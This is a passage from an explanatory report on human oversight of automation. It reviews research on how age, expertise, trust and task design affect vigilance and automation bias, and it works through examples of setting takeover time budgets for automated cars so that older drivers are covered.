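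| Age | Signals missed, out of 40 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 40–50 | 1.07 | 1.33 |
| 60–70 | 2.47 | 3.13 |

Misses and false alarms both rose with age, so the older people were worse at telling signals from non-signals, rather than more cautious about reporting them. All three groups found the signals about equally quickly in the first half-hour. The oldest group had slowed significantly by the second half-hour, while the other two slowed significantly only in the last. Even so, the oldest group missed only about 6 per cent of the signals.

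The oldest group was no more tired than the others at the end, and was more interested in the task. Thackray and Touchstone suggested that bifocal glasses might partly explain the age gap, because wearers often have to tilt their heads to read a screen. If so, a better-placed display would narrow the gap.

Harwood and colleagues also found lower sensitivity in older adults. Fifteen people aged 18 to 24 and 15 aged 66 to 77 spent an hour looking for a missing line in one of five circles, each shown for a quarter of a second. Sensitivity did not fall significantly over the hour in either group. However, Harwood and colleagues excluded five volunteers who could not catch 80 per cent of signals during practice while keeping false alarms to 10 per cent or less, so the results leave out the weakest watchers.

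### The ages in between

Most of these experiments compare students with pensioners and leave out most of the workforce. Fortenbaugh, DeGutis and colleagues (2015) tested 10,430 people online in *Sustained Attention Across the Life Span in a Sample of 10,000*. Pictures of scenes faded gradually from one to the next, and people pressed a key for the common kind but not the rare kind. Sensitivity rose through early adulthood, peaked in the early 40s and then gradually fell. Caution increased steadily with age.

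Here caution means being slower to press the key, which helps when people must hold back at the rare event. On Mackworth's clock, people must press to report a signal, so the same reluctance would make them miss more signals. A cautious person may therefore look like a good watcher on one test and a poor one on another, even with the same sensitivity on both.

Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, gave the same test to 1,758 paid participants from six online recruitment services. Overall, caution again rose with age, and sensitivity showed no straight-line trend, although a straight line would miss a peak in the middle of the age range. The recruitment source made much more difference than age. At age 48, sensitivity was 0.6 lower among people from survey panels than among those from sites where workers choose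 their own tasks. On one of those sites, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, sensitivity rose by almost 0.8 across a 40-year age span. A researcher who recruited only there would conclude that older people are far better at keeping watch.

Cohen and colleagues recorded no data from people who failed three simple attention checks, so even this broad sample provides little evidence about the least attentive people.

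### Why the results differ

How well people keep watch depends heavily on how clearly they can see the signal. Robison and colleagues cite a 1989 experiment by Parasuraman, Nestor and Greenwood, which used a rapid series of degraded digits. Adults aged 65 to 78 had a lower hit rate than adults aged 21 to 29, and their hit rate fell more over time, especially when the digits were hard to see. Sensitivity, however, changed over time in the same way in both age groups. This agrees with the experiment with six levels of degradation, which compared sensitivity rather than hits. The older adults' extra misses towards the end may therefore have come partly from a growing reluctance to report signals, as with Watcher A.

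The pace of events and the load on memory also matter. *Vigilance and Sustained Attention*, an unsigned wiki entry, summarises a 1979 experiment by Parasuraman in which people lost sensitivity over time only if events came quickly and they also had to hold something in memory. The radar task required both memory and search, because people had to remember the altitude limits and find the one reading in 16 that broke them, while Robison and colleagues' task required neither.

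Older people also do better when they can take their time. In the pooled SART studies, they were slower but more accurate than younger people, which seems a sensible trade. An experiment in Dublin removed most of that choice by telling people to respond when a cue appeared, and adults in their 60s and 70s then made more errors than those in their 20s and 30s. An age gap among overseers may therefore appear only when a conveyor belt or a countdown sets their pace.

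### Interest, effort and pay

Many of the younger volunteers in this research are students with little reason to care about the result. Robison and colleagues gave their students course credit and paid their older adults $10 an hour. The older group reported more motivation and less drowsiness. Differences in motivation, drowsiness and perceived difficulty did not fully explain why only the younger group slowed down, but the unequal rewards make it hard to attribute the slowdown to age alone.

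In a more direct test, *Age differences in motivation drive performance*, Hanzal, Learmonth and colleagues (2025) gave a version of the SART to 25 students with a mean age of 19 and 25 older adults with a mean age of 69.5. They adjusted the time allowed for each response until each person was right about 92 per cent of the time. The older adults did not need more time than the students. The researchers then added a surprise round, with £50 for the person who improved most in each age group. Both groups became more accurate, but the students improved much more. Their sensitivity also rose, so their improvement did not come only from changing how readily they pressed the key.

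Hanzal and colleagues conclude that motivation is the main reason for age differences on such tasks, but their experiment doesn't fully support this. Everyone had a break before the prize round, and no comparison group did the extra round without a prize, so rest may account for some of the improvement. The experiment is still good evidence that a bored student can score well below their ability. Pay cannot explain every age difference, because Harwood and colleagues' students also worked for course credit and outperformed the older adults.

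People can score equally well on a monitoring task while putting in different amounts of effort. In *Age differences in perceived workload across a short vigil*, Bunce and Sisa tested 50 charity workers, 26 aged 16 to 35 and 24 aged 45 to 65, on a nine-minute task with degraded digits. Both groups performed equally well and declined equally, but the older workers reported a much larger increase in workload. The task was too short to show whether they could have kept up that effort all afternoon.

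### What practice removes

In one experiment, 36 young, middle-aged and older adults did a 30-minute vigilance task 20 times. Events appeared 15 or 40 times a minute. With practice, participants caught more signals and raised fewer false alarms, until their performance nearly levelled off.

Even after practice, everyone's performance still declined during each session, though less than before. The age differences hardly shrank, and older adults still caught fewer signals and raised more false alarms. Practice removed the harm from the faster pace only for the young adults. Training is therefore worthwhile, but employers should not expect it to make everyone equally good or to make a long watch safe. Slowing the stream of events may help older overseers more than another week of practice.

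### Two explanations for the decrement

Resource theory holds that watching is hard work and gradually uses up a limited supply of attention. *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026) calls this the dominant explanation. The theory predicts that people will fail sooner when the signal is faint or the pace is fast, and that those with the least capacity to spare, such as people who are tired or have poor eyesight, will fail first. Mindlessness theory holds that watching is so easy and dull that people stop attending to it and respond automatically. It predicts that people who find the job easy and have little interest in it will fail first.

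Each theory fits some of the age results better than others. The factory inspection experiment supports mindlessness theory, since the younger adults got worse as pressing the key became routine. The older adults in Robison and colleagues' study found the task more demanding than the younger adults did, yet they did not slow down, which is hard to reconcile with resource theory. But the oldest people at the radar display stayed more interested than the others and still declined sooner, which mindlessness theory does not easily explain.

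Physiological evidence mostly favours resource theory. Harwood and colleagues report that people rate vigilance tasks as hard work, and that blood flow in the brain slows during a watch but not when people look at the same display without a task. Their own experiment weakens that argument a little, because blood flow slowed in both age groups but sensitivity did not fall. It is safest for designers to assume that both kinds of failure happen. Rest should help people who have run out of attention, and a more engaging job should help those who have stopped bothering.

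### Longer and more realistic watches

None of the age comparisons above lasted longer than about two hours, and most used displays far simpler than a real control room. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* notes that much of the research on the decrement relies on highly controlled laboratory tasks. The effect may be smaller or less regular in other work. The decrement has been less consistent in experiments where people judge the meaning of symbols, such as numerical readings, than in those that test fine visual discrimination. Checking an AI system's written output is probably closer to judging readings than to watching a clock hand.

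Vigilance can decline even in realistic simulations. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) describes military drone missions as often monotonous, and cites a simulated mission of about 32 minutes in which people became worse at detecting threat warnings. Automation may add to the problem because operators who once controlled a system now only monitor it.

Workplaces often measure alertness with a task that is easier than detecting a problem. Many trains have a pedal or button that the driver must press from time to time to prove they are awake. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) reports that drivers can learn to do this automatically and keep doing it correctly after they have lost track of what is happening around them. Prompts that ask a driver to touch the steering wheel, or a reviewer to click "still here", may well have the same weakness, because they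 show that someone is present but not that the person would notice an error.

*The Sustained Attention Paradox* argues that attention declines quickly whatever a person's expertise or motivation, and that designers should work around this instead of relying on training or willpower. The first claim is too strong, since the older adults held steady for 30 minutes and the students improved when offered a prize. The design advice is still sound, because few employers can offer prizes regularly. *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments* (2026) reviewed 52 studies and found 18 kinds of remedy. Breaks, sleep and changes to the task were among the most practical for everyday use.

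### The weakest watcher depends on the job

In a fast, repetitive approval job, the person most likely to miss an error may be a capable 21-year-old who works quickly and finds the job dull. On a crowded display with faint signals, an older person, or anyone who sees or searches less well, is more likely to miss one. An employer who turned away older applicants for the approval job could be rejecting the people best at catching errors.

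Changing the job can also change who struggles. When people in the inspection experiment pressed a key for the bad parts instead of the good ones, the large age difference became small. Many screens for reviewing AI decisions resemble the harder version, because the reviewer clicks "approve" hundreds of times and has to break the habit to stop an error. A designer could require an equally deliberate response to every case, or show cases more slowly. On a crowded display, showing fewer items at once and making changes easier to see would help more.

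A good score on one vigilance test is weak evidence that someone will do well in a different job. A useful trial has the same kind of signal, pace and response as the real work and lasts as long as the real watch. It also has to keep the volunteers who do badly during practice. Even such a trial will not show how people check less once they trust a reliable system.

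## Measuring who stops checking a reliable system

Researchers have studied complacency in cockpit simulations since the early 1990s, and over-reliance on AI advice more recently. They have found that the design of the job strongly affects how much people check, but the evidence about who checks least is weaker and often contradictory.

### What to measure

The most direct measure is the share of the automation's failures that the person catches. Experimenters have to count these separately from the faults that the automation deals with, because a good system can hide a poor overseer. If the system handles a share *r* of all faults and the overseer catches a share *h* of the rest, together they deal with

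r + (1 − r) × h

Suppose the system handles 87.5 per cent of faults. An overseer who catches 40 per cent of the rest raises the total to 92.5 per cent, and one who catches 80 per cent raises it to 97.5 per cent. The first overseer lets through three times as many faults as the second, although the totals differ by only five percentage points.

A comparison group without the automation is also necessary. *Automation* describes an experiment in which people with a decision aid responded correctly to 88.67 per cent of the events that the aid got right, while people without it responded correctly to 83.68 per cent. However, the aid also seemed to make people miss events that it failed to flag. Researchers call this an error of omission, and acting on wrong advice an error of commission. An average over all the events would have combined the aid's benefit with its harm.

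Another approach is to record how often people look at the raw information, for example by tracking their eyes or counting how often they open the underlying file. These records can reveal a lack of checking before anything has gone wrong, but they don't show whether people noticed what they looked at. In one experiment on automated aids, some errors of commission came from incomplete checking. In other cases, people saw information that contradicted the aid and dismissed it, or looked at it without taking it in.

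Experiments on AI advice most often count how many times people agree with a wrong recommendation, according to Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants. That count overstates automation bias unless the researchers also know what people would have answered alone, since some would have made the same mistake anyway. For numerical judgements, researchers can use the *weight of advice*:

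weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

An assessor who first estimates a repair at £400, sees a computer's estimate of £600 and settles on £550 has given the advice a weight of 0.75. That weight is too high if the computer was wrong and too low if it was right, so the measure is useful only when the experimenter knows the correct answer.

### Constant and varying reliability

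Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a desktop flight simulator. Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and moved fuel between tanks by hand, while software monitored the gauges and corrected faults.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the procedure in detail for 24 people aged 19 to 43. Sixteen faults occurred on the four gauges every ten minutes. If the software caught a fault, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. If it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key.

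The software caught 14 of every 16 faults for some participants and 9 of every 16 for others. For the rest, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes. Everyone worked four half-hour sessions, and the software corrected no faults in the last 20 minutes of the final session.

In the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly. In every later ten-minute block, people whose software varied in reliability caught significantly more of its misses. After 40 minutes they were catching more than 80 per cent, while the detection rate of people whose software had constant reliability stayed low. When the software shut down, the constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up. Both groups had detected faults well when they did the whole job by hand, so a difference in skill does not explain the gap.

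People whose software missed seven faults in 16 did no better than people whose software missed two. The software's consistency seems to have mattered more than how many faults it caught, but the experiment had only 24 people, split into four groups, and could easily have missed a difference.

Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Detection suffered only when people had other work to do.

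Real systems usually fail much less often than this software did. In a 1996 experiment by Molloy and Parasuraman, the automation failed only once in a session. People with several tasks to do were less likely to notice the failure if it came late in the session than if it came early.

These results fit Parasuraman and Manzey's account, in which people shift their attention from automation that works to their other tasks. But a reviewer with a single task may still be prone to automation bias. Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which found this bias in single tasks, and more of it when the automation's work was hard to verify.

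### When checking less is rational

Checking a reliable system less often can be sensible. In the flight simulator, the experimenters told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, while also requiring them to supervise the software. A participant who seldom glanced at the gauges was partly following instructions. We need a standard for how much checking the task warranted before we call that complacency.

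For someone who reviews a system's outputs one at a time, a check is worth making if

p × q × L > c

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *q* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* is the cost of a missed error and *c* is the cost of the check. The figures below are illustrative, with costs in minutes of work.

| Situation | p | q | L | Expected saving | Cost of check | Worth checking? |
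|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | 2% | 80% | 100 | 1.6 | 1 | Yes |
| More reliable system | 1% | 80% | 100 | 0.8 | 1 | No |
| Less skilled reviewer | 2% | 40% | 100 | 0.8 | 1 | No |
| Slower reviewer | 2% | 80% | 100 | 1.6 | 2 | No |
| More reliable system, high stakes | 1% | 80% | 1,000 | 8 | 1 | Yes |

A reviewer who skips checks in the ordinary case is complacent by this standard, but the slower reviewer who does the same is not, because each check takes more time than it is worth. Telling the slower reviewer to be more careful would not make checks any faster, whereas a screen that halved the time for a check would make checking worthwhile. The less skilled reviewer needs training or clearer evidence, because more checks of the same quality would achieve little.

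The reviewer and the organisation may also disagree about *L*. Checking a benefit decision takes a caseworker a minute, while a mistake mostly harms the claimant. Skipping the check may be rational for the caseworker but still unacceptable, so the organisation has to decide how serious a missed error is, including the harm to other people.

An organisation could tell the two explanations apart by raising the rate of seeded errors from 1 to 4 per cent, telling reviewers about the change and measuring how much they check. Reviewers who are weighing whether checking is worth the effort should check more. If a reviewer's checking hardly changes, their level of checking is probably a habit.

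Reviewers rarely know the true error rate, however, and must estimate it from experience. At an error rate of 2 per cent, a reviewer has about a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no errors in 50 outputs. At 0.5 per cent, the chance is about 78 per cent. Some reviewers will therefore overestimate a system's reliability through luck alone, whatever their age or character. If they then stop checking, they won't find the errors that would correct their view.

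*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies a similar idea to earlier flight-simulation data. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention between the tasks, and it implies that people should have looked at the gauges equally often however reliable the software was. This result differs from the calculation above because gauge faults disappear after a few seconds, while the outputs in that calculation wait for a reviewer. Anyone who wants to catch every gauge fault has to keep looking at short intervals, however rare the faults are.

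People using software with constant, high reliability monitored it less efficiently than the model's optimum, but they became more efficient over time. If growing trust had made them complacent, they should have become less efficient, so there is good reason to doubt that their poor detection was simply complacency. Their monitoring was still inadequate, and a designer would have to fix it.

### Are older people more prone to over-reliance?

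Ho, Kiff and colleagues, in *A Model of Trust and Reliance of Automation Technology for Older Users*, reviewed the early experiments and concluded that older people were at greater risk. In a simulation of managing medicines, a computer reminded people what to take, when and how much, but sometimes it missed a dose or told them the wrong amount. Older adults trusted the computer more than younger adults did, and were more likely to miss a dose when no reminder came and to take a wrong dose when the computer told them to. They often made these errors even when the computer was right only 67.5 per cent of the time.

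If anything, the older adults monitored the automation more than the younger adults did. Ho and colleagues suggest that people with poorer working memory have to look again because they forget what they saw. They may also not remember the correct regimen clearly enough to compare the instructions with it. A designer who measured only how often people looked would have rated the older group as more careful.

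Older people may also adjust less to how a machine behaves. In an experiment by Sanford and Maule, people searched for faults in three machines, which produced 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the faults. With experience, younger adults looked more often at the least reliable machine, but older adults did not. Failing to adjust in this way is closer to a failure of rational sampling than checking rarely is.

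The evidence is mixed. In *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability*, McCarley, Wiegmann and colleagues (2003) gave 45 younger and 45 older adults a simulated luggage X-ray task, some with an automated aid and some without. The aid flagged 90 per cent of the targets but also 25 per cent of the harmless bags. The aid improved sensitivity only among the younger adults, which suggests the older ones used its advice too little.

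The kind of mistake may explain part of this difference. A user who checks the bag after a false alarm finds nothing, so false alarms may damage trust quickly. When a reminder fails to appear, a forgetful person has no sign that anything went wrong. Older people could therefore ignore an aid that raises too many alarms and depend too much on one that fails silently.

Ho and colleagues offer workload as another explanation. In a flight simulation with three tasks at once, Vincenzi and Mouloua found that high reliability made both age groups worse at detecting failures, and older adults worst of all. Other researchers found no age difference in complacency in experiments with only one or two tasks. Ho and colleagues conclude that age differences appear only when workload is high.

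That conclusion is probably too firm. In a later experiment, unreliable automation hurt both younger and older adults, but only when workload was low. In another, the two age groups did not differ significantly in complacency. Romeo and Conti describe a 2024 experiment by Kücking and others in which 210 nurses and doctors assessed wounds with AI support, and age did not significantly predict automation bias. These were trained people doing familiar work, so the result may be a better guide to hospital staff than to older patients managing medicines at home.

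### Working memory

In a 2016 experiment, older adults with better working memory performed better than other older adults when the automation was correct, but all of them performed poorly when it was wrong. This is evidence against the idea that poor working memory causes over-reliance, because if it did, those with better memories should have done better when the automation failed.

In another experiment, which used a targeting task, working memory did not predict complacency in either age group. Both groups were more complacent with automation that demanded less of their memory, so a designer who reduces the demand on memory may encourage people to check less. The evidence gives little support for choosing overseers by a memory test. Showing reviewers the facts they need for a check is still sensible, because they cannot compare an output with something they have forgotten.

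### Are experts protected?

Expertise gives only partial protection against wrong automated advice. Romeo and Conti describe a 2018 experiment by Bond and others in which 30 doctors interpreted heart traces, 15 of them in specialist cardiology training. When the automated diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell from 85 to 42 per cent among the cardiology trainees and from 86 to 27 per cent among the others. The two groups started out almost equal, so the extra training seems to have helped mainly in resisting bad advice.

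In the wound experiment, people with better diagnostic skills and training in wound care were less likely to agree with false recommendations. That suggests that knowing the particular task matters more than general seniority. Senior people can also trust the machine too much. In a 2021 experiment by Keding and Meissner, AI advice improved 150 senior executives' decisions about research investment, but it also led them to overestimate the advice's reliability.

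Experts do not always act on their own scepticism. In one experiment, radiologists rated AI advice as lower in quality but relied on it anyway. An employer who asks staff whether they trust a system will therefore learn little about whether they can overrule it when it is wrong.

In a 2024 study by Horowitz and Kahn, people who knew very little about AI tended to avoid relying on it, people with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and people with extensive knowledge came closest to relying on it the right amount. A short course on AI could therefore make over-reliance worse if it mainly moves people from little knowledge to moderate knowledge. Experience of the system's mistakes on the job might be more useful.

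### Trust and confidence

People who trust a system more tend to rely on it more, but trust is a poor predictor of how much a particular person will rely on it. In a 2025 experiment on skin diagnosis, Küper and others found that trust explained at most 24.1 per cent of the variation in how much people relied on AI advice.

Researchers distinguish a general disposition to trust from *situational trust*, which is trust in a particular system on a particular task. Küper and others found that people with a trusting disposition had more situational trust, which led them to over-rely. In a 2024 experiment with an economic game, Klingbeil and others found that people with more situational trust followed advice more, but people with a more trusting disposition followed it slightly less. Both experiments linked situational trust to greater reliance, but their results for disposition conflict, so a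 personality questionnaire is a weak basis for choosing overseers.

In a study of pilots' strategies for using automation, confidence in one's own monitoring reduced the potential for complacency but also limited how well people managed their workload. Someone who trusts only themselves may check everything and then have no time for the rest of the job. Confidence also doesn't protect people who lack skill. In the experiment on heart traces, the less specialised doctors were vulnerable even when they felt sure.

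People's existing beliefs also affect when they follow a system. In an experiment on decisions about teachers' contracts, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no general tendency to follow the algorithm, but participants followed a low score more readily when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than when the name was Dutch. A test that averages over all cases could make a reviewer with this bias look independent, even though they follow the system where it does most harm.

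### What makes people check more

Letting trainees experience failures has some of the best support. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner and others, one group encountered rare failures of a fault-diagnosis aid during training, while another was only told that the aid could fail. The first group checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, although the training did not completely eliminate insufficient checking. A later experiment found that failures affected people's behaviour more strongly than a run of good performance did.

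The timing of failures also affects how much people rely on a system. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Nourani and others in which people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors than people who saw its weaknesses first, who underestimated what it could do. Novices were more prone to automation bias, while experts adjusted their trust over time. A training course could mix correct and incorrect outputs from the first day, so that trainees neither overestimate nor underestimate the system.

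Another option is to hand the automated task back to the person from time to time. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) found that this improved monitoring, whether a preset model or the person's own performance determined the handover. When Ho and colleagues wrote their review, no one had tried such measures with older people. Handing work back also adds to the workload, so it may not help people who are already struggling, even though it helped young volunteers.

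Buçinca and others (2021) tested several *cognitive forcing functions*, which are features that make people think before they accept an AI's advice. People had to decide before seeing the recommendation, wait for it, or ask for it. These features reduced over-reliance on wrong recommendations more than simple explanations did. They helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, so they may widen the gap between overseers even while the average improves. Participants preferred the simpler systems, which suggests that satisfaction surveys could lead a company to remove a feature that works.

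Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's has drawbacks. In a 2023 medical experiment by Cabitza and others, some people who judged first stuck to their own answer when the AI disagreed, and some who found that it agreed with them trusted it too much afterwards. People who saw the AI's answer first were more accurate overall, but more easily misled when it was wrong. The better order therefore depends on how often the system errs and how harmful its errors are.

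In an experiment on choosing job applicants, Kupfer and others found that telling people about possible system errors made them check more, while stressing their responsibility for the decision made no significant difference. People who checked more thoroughly chose more suitable applicants. A list of mistakes the system makes is therefore likely to help an employer's reviewers more than a reminder that they are accountable.

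Explanations have often failed to help people check a system's recommendations. Naiseh and others (2023) found that offering different kinds of explanation did not significantly help people spot wrong recommendations, and Cecil and others (2024) found that complex explanations added to mental load. In a 2025 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, feedback meant to help people calibrate their trust did not help either. Teaching beginners the subject looks more promising. Dikmen and Burns (2022) found that non-experts relied less on incorrect AI predictions when they were given knowledge about the task.

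More time is also a remedy, but an employer can easily take it away. Cao and others (2023) found that the AI's suggestion influenced people more when they had less time to decide after seeing it, and that people relied more on their own judgement when they had longer to look at the case beforehand. The effect was weaker on tasks that needed more logical reasoning. A slower reviewer under a strict quota may have no time to check at all, which would look the same as complacency in the records.

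## Choosing whom the arrangement must serve

However much time or help a designer gives overseers, some will need more. Designers often decide how many people this will be without saying so, by borrowing a figure from an earlier experiment. They can make the decision explicit by using one of four rules. They can design for the average person, or for a set percentage of everyone, such as the quickest 99 per cent. They can also require that no group, such as older or younger drivers, fails more often than a set rate, or they can set a minimum ability and exclude people below it. These rules produce very different designs from the same measurements.

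### One experiment, four time budgets

In Li and colleagues' driving experiment, people who had been reading aloud took over after 3.10 seconds on average if they were younger and 4.47 seconds if they were older. Estimating how many would miss a given time budget also takes the spread of the times and the shape of their distribution. The overall standard deviations were 0.86 seconds for the younger group and 1.71 for the older. For the shape, a reasonable assumption is a lognormal distribution, which is skewed to the right and in which the logarithms of the times follow a normal curve. For a mean *m* and a standard deviation *s*, its two parameters are

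σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) and μ = ln(m) − σ²/2

and the share of drivers who miss a time budget *T* is the part of a standard normal curve that lies above

z = (ln(T) − μ) / σ

For the older readers, σ is 0.370 and μ is 1.429. A 7-second budget gives a z of 1.40, and 8.1 per cent of a normal curve lies above that. For the younger readers, σ is 0.272, μ is 1.094 and z is 3.13, so only 0.09 per cent are late. If a fifth of all drivers are older, the rules compare as follows:

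| Basis for the budget | Time budget | Younger drivers late | Older drivers late | All drivers late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average takeover time | 3.4 s | 32% | 71% | 40% |
| Common experimental budget | 7.0 s | 0.09% | 8.1% | 1.7% |
| 1% of all drivers late | 7.7 s | 0.03% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| At most 1% of each group late | 9.9 s | Almost none | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Older drivers excluded, 1% of the rest late | 5.6 s | 1.0% | Excluded | 1.0% of those admitted |

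These times include no takeover buffer. Adding 3 seconds for a lane change raises the longest budget from 9.9 to 12.9 seconds, so at 120 km/h the car would have to recognise the problem about 430 metres ahead.

The standard deviations are a weak point, because they combine drivers who were reading with drivers who were watching the road. If older drivers' times varied equally in both conditions, the standard deviation for reading alone would be about 1.34 seconds. A 7-second budget would then be too short for 4.7 per cent of older drivers who were reading, and limiting failures to 1 per cent would require 8.5 seconds. If the spread grew in proportion to the mean, the standard deviation for reading would be about 1.68 seconds, almost the figure used here. The second assumption is more plausible, since takeover times usually vary more when they are longer.

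The estimate also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. A normal curve would put the 1 per cent point for older drivers at 8.4 seconds instead of 9.9. The experiment had only 39 older drivers, too few to tell which curve better describes the slowest 1 per cent.

Urgency also changes takeover times. These drivers had 20 seconds, which Liang and colleagues class as low urgency (15 seconds or more); they class 8 seconds or less as high. Drivers given only 7 seconds would probably respond sooner and then drive less well. The 8 per cent is therefore useful for comparing the rules, but it is a poor forecast of how many older drivers would be late on a real motorway.

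### The average and the percentile

A small experiment can estimate the average fairly well, whereas estimating the slowest 1 per cent takes far more data. The average also suits tasks in which acting too early does about as much harm as acting too late, such as deciding how long to display a notice that the reader can reopen. In a takeover, however, a driver loses a few seconds of reading if the request comes early, while a late request can cause a crash. In the example, a budget equal to the average takeover time leaves 40 per cent of drivers without control when the automation reaches its limit.

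Fitting the arrangement to a percentile of the whole population deals with most of that problem. Every person's failure counts equally, and nobody has to decide who belongs to which group. The designer must also state a failure rate, which a regulator or customer can dispute.

The designer can choose the percentile by weighing the harm from late takeovers against the reading time lost to earlier interruptions. Lengthening the time budget from 7.7 to 9.9 seconds prevents about 8 late takeovers in every 1,000. It also interrupts all 1,000 drivers 2.2 seconds sooner, so they lose a combined four and a half minutes or so of reading time for each late takeover prevented. That is a very good trade if late takeovers often end in crashes, but a poor one if the car can simply stop safely in its lane.

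The main objection is that an overall failure rate does not show who fails. At 7.7 seconds, about 98 per cent of the late drivers are older, although older people make up only a fifth of drivers. The rule also protects a group less as the group gets smaller. If a tenth of drivers were older instead of a fifth, a budget of about 6.9 seconds would keep the overall rate at 1 per cent, but about 9 per cent of older drivers would be late, even though their abilities had not changed. If some of them then stopped using the system, the next round of data would seem to justify an even shorter budget.

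### The same ceiling for every group

A ceiling on each group's failure rate prevents this. The best argument for it compares what individuals stand to lose. A 9.9-second budget makes a quick driver put down a book a few seconds early, while a 7.7-second budget leaves an older driver with about a one in twenty chance of being late at each takeover. Sparing many quick drivers a small inconvenience does not obviously justify a large risk to someone else, even if the inconveniences add up to more in total.

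A ceiling is also better than a requirement that all groups fail equally often. A carmaker could meet that requirement by making the system worse for younger drivers, which would help nobody. A ceiling allows groups that fail less often than the limit to keep their lower rate.

The extra time mainly disadvantages people who don't need it. Younger drivers need only 5.6 seconds to reach a 1 per cent failure rate, so a system with a 9.9-second budget calls them back more than 4 seconds sooner than necessary. Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve as the budget rises above the driver's takeover time but get worse again when it becomes unnecessarily long, partly because drivers become less alert. The slower design may therefore be less safe for quick drivers as well as less convenient, though the published evidence doesn't show how long the budget must be before safety declines.

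A long time budget also restricts where the system can work. At 120 km/h, a car travels 330 metres in 9.9 seconds. A carmaker whose sensors cannot detect hazards that far ahead would have to lower the system's top speed or switch it off on winding roads, and every customer would get less use out of it.

Critics can also ask which groups count. A budget that works for 99 per cent of people over 60 may fail many of those over 80. Each finer division lengthens the budget and leaves fewer people in each group from whom to estimate a failure rate. If every driver is treated as a separate group, the designer has to adjust the budget for each person.

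The ceiling is still the best starting point where a failure can kill someone and allowing extra time does little harm. Checking a few groups whose members are likely to be slow for different reasons will reveal problems that an overall percentile hides. When the task is taking over from an automated vehicle, older drivers and novices are obvious choices.

### Setting a minimum ability

The case for excluding slow overseers is strongest when a failure harms other people and the designer cannot slow the task down. Passengers and other road users did not agree to share a slow driver's risk. Some jobs also allow only a few seconds whatever the designer does, so a generous time budget on paper won't help an overseer who needs longer. Exclusion also allows a faster design for everyone else. In the example, the time budget falls to 5.6 seconds.

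Older people can lose a lot if a rule shuts them out of using automation. FHWA, the American highway agency, explains its guidance on older road users by noting that independence requires mobility, which most people get from a car. Li and colleagues describe how older drivers already restrict themselves, for example by avoiding night driving, heavy traffic and unfamiliar routes, until some stop driving altogether. These restrictions reduce their independence and wellbeing. Li and colleagues also see automation as a way for older people to keep driving safely for longer, so such a rule would deny the technology to some of the people with most to gain.

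The effect of excluding a person depends on what they are excluded from. A driver barred from using conditional automation can still drive by hand, and so loses less than a driver whose licence is taken away. But if that driver is safer with the automation, the rule makes the roads more dangerous even though it looks like a safety measure.

Exclusion also depends on a good test, and age is a bad one. When drivers have 7 seconds to take over, 8 per cent of older drivers' takeovers come too late, so barring all older drivers would also prevent the 92 per cent that come in time. Testing the ability to take over in time would work better, but only if the same people are repeatedly late. Each of Li and colleagues' drivers took over only once while reading, so we can't tell from their data whether this is true.

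An employer can test people on the job itself and give other work to those who fail. A carmaker can do neither, and if the manual warns drivers who react slowly not to use the system, hardly any of them will stop using it.

### The reaction time in road design

Road engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. They design roads so that drivers can see far enough ahead to stop, and that distance depends partly on how long drivers take to start braking. AASHTO's *A Policy on Geometric Design of Highways and Streets* (1994), the design guide of the American state highway officials' association, requires a reaction time long enough for nearly all drivers under most conditions. It applies the percentile rule to all drivers as a single group and adopts 2.5 seconds, which was enough for about 90 per cent of drivers in one of the studies behind it.

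On a level road, the stopping distance in feet is

1.47 × V × t + 1.075 × V² / a

where V is the speed in miles an hour, t the reaction time in seconds and a the deceleration in feet per second squared. TxDOT's *9.2.6 Stopping Sight Distance*, from the Texas transport department's design manual, uses 2.5 seconds and 11.2 ft/s². At 60 mph, those values give 221 feet for reacting and 346 for braking, or 566 feet in all before rounding.

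The braking figure is cautious too, and few drivers are both slow to react and gentle on the brakes, so the combined standard covers more people than either percentile alone suggests. Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow (2025), in *Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design*, estimated from recorded crashes and near-crashes that about 3 per cent of stops from 60 mph would need more than the standard distance. Even those drivers are safe unless something blocks the road at the edge of their view. A takeover request usually comes because there is already a problem ahead, so luck is much less likely to save a slow driver. If a carmaker adopted the road engineers' 90 per cent for takeovers, the time budget in the worked example would be about 4.8 seconds, and 35 per cent of older drivers would be late.

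The road standard is also fairer to older people than a takeover budget set the same way would be, because age makes little difference to how fast attentive drivers brake. In *Brake Perception-Reaction Times of Older and Younger Drivers*, researchers released a large barrel towards the path of drivers who thought they were judging the quality of the road. The mean reaction time was 1.5 seconds and the 85th percentile was 1.9 seconds, with no difference between age groups, although most of the very fastest drivers were young. A percentile of all drivers serves each age group about equally when the groups' reaction times have nearly the same distribution, but that isn't the case for drivers who have been reading behind the wheel of an automated car.

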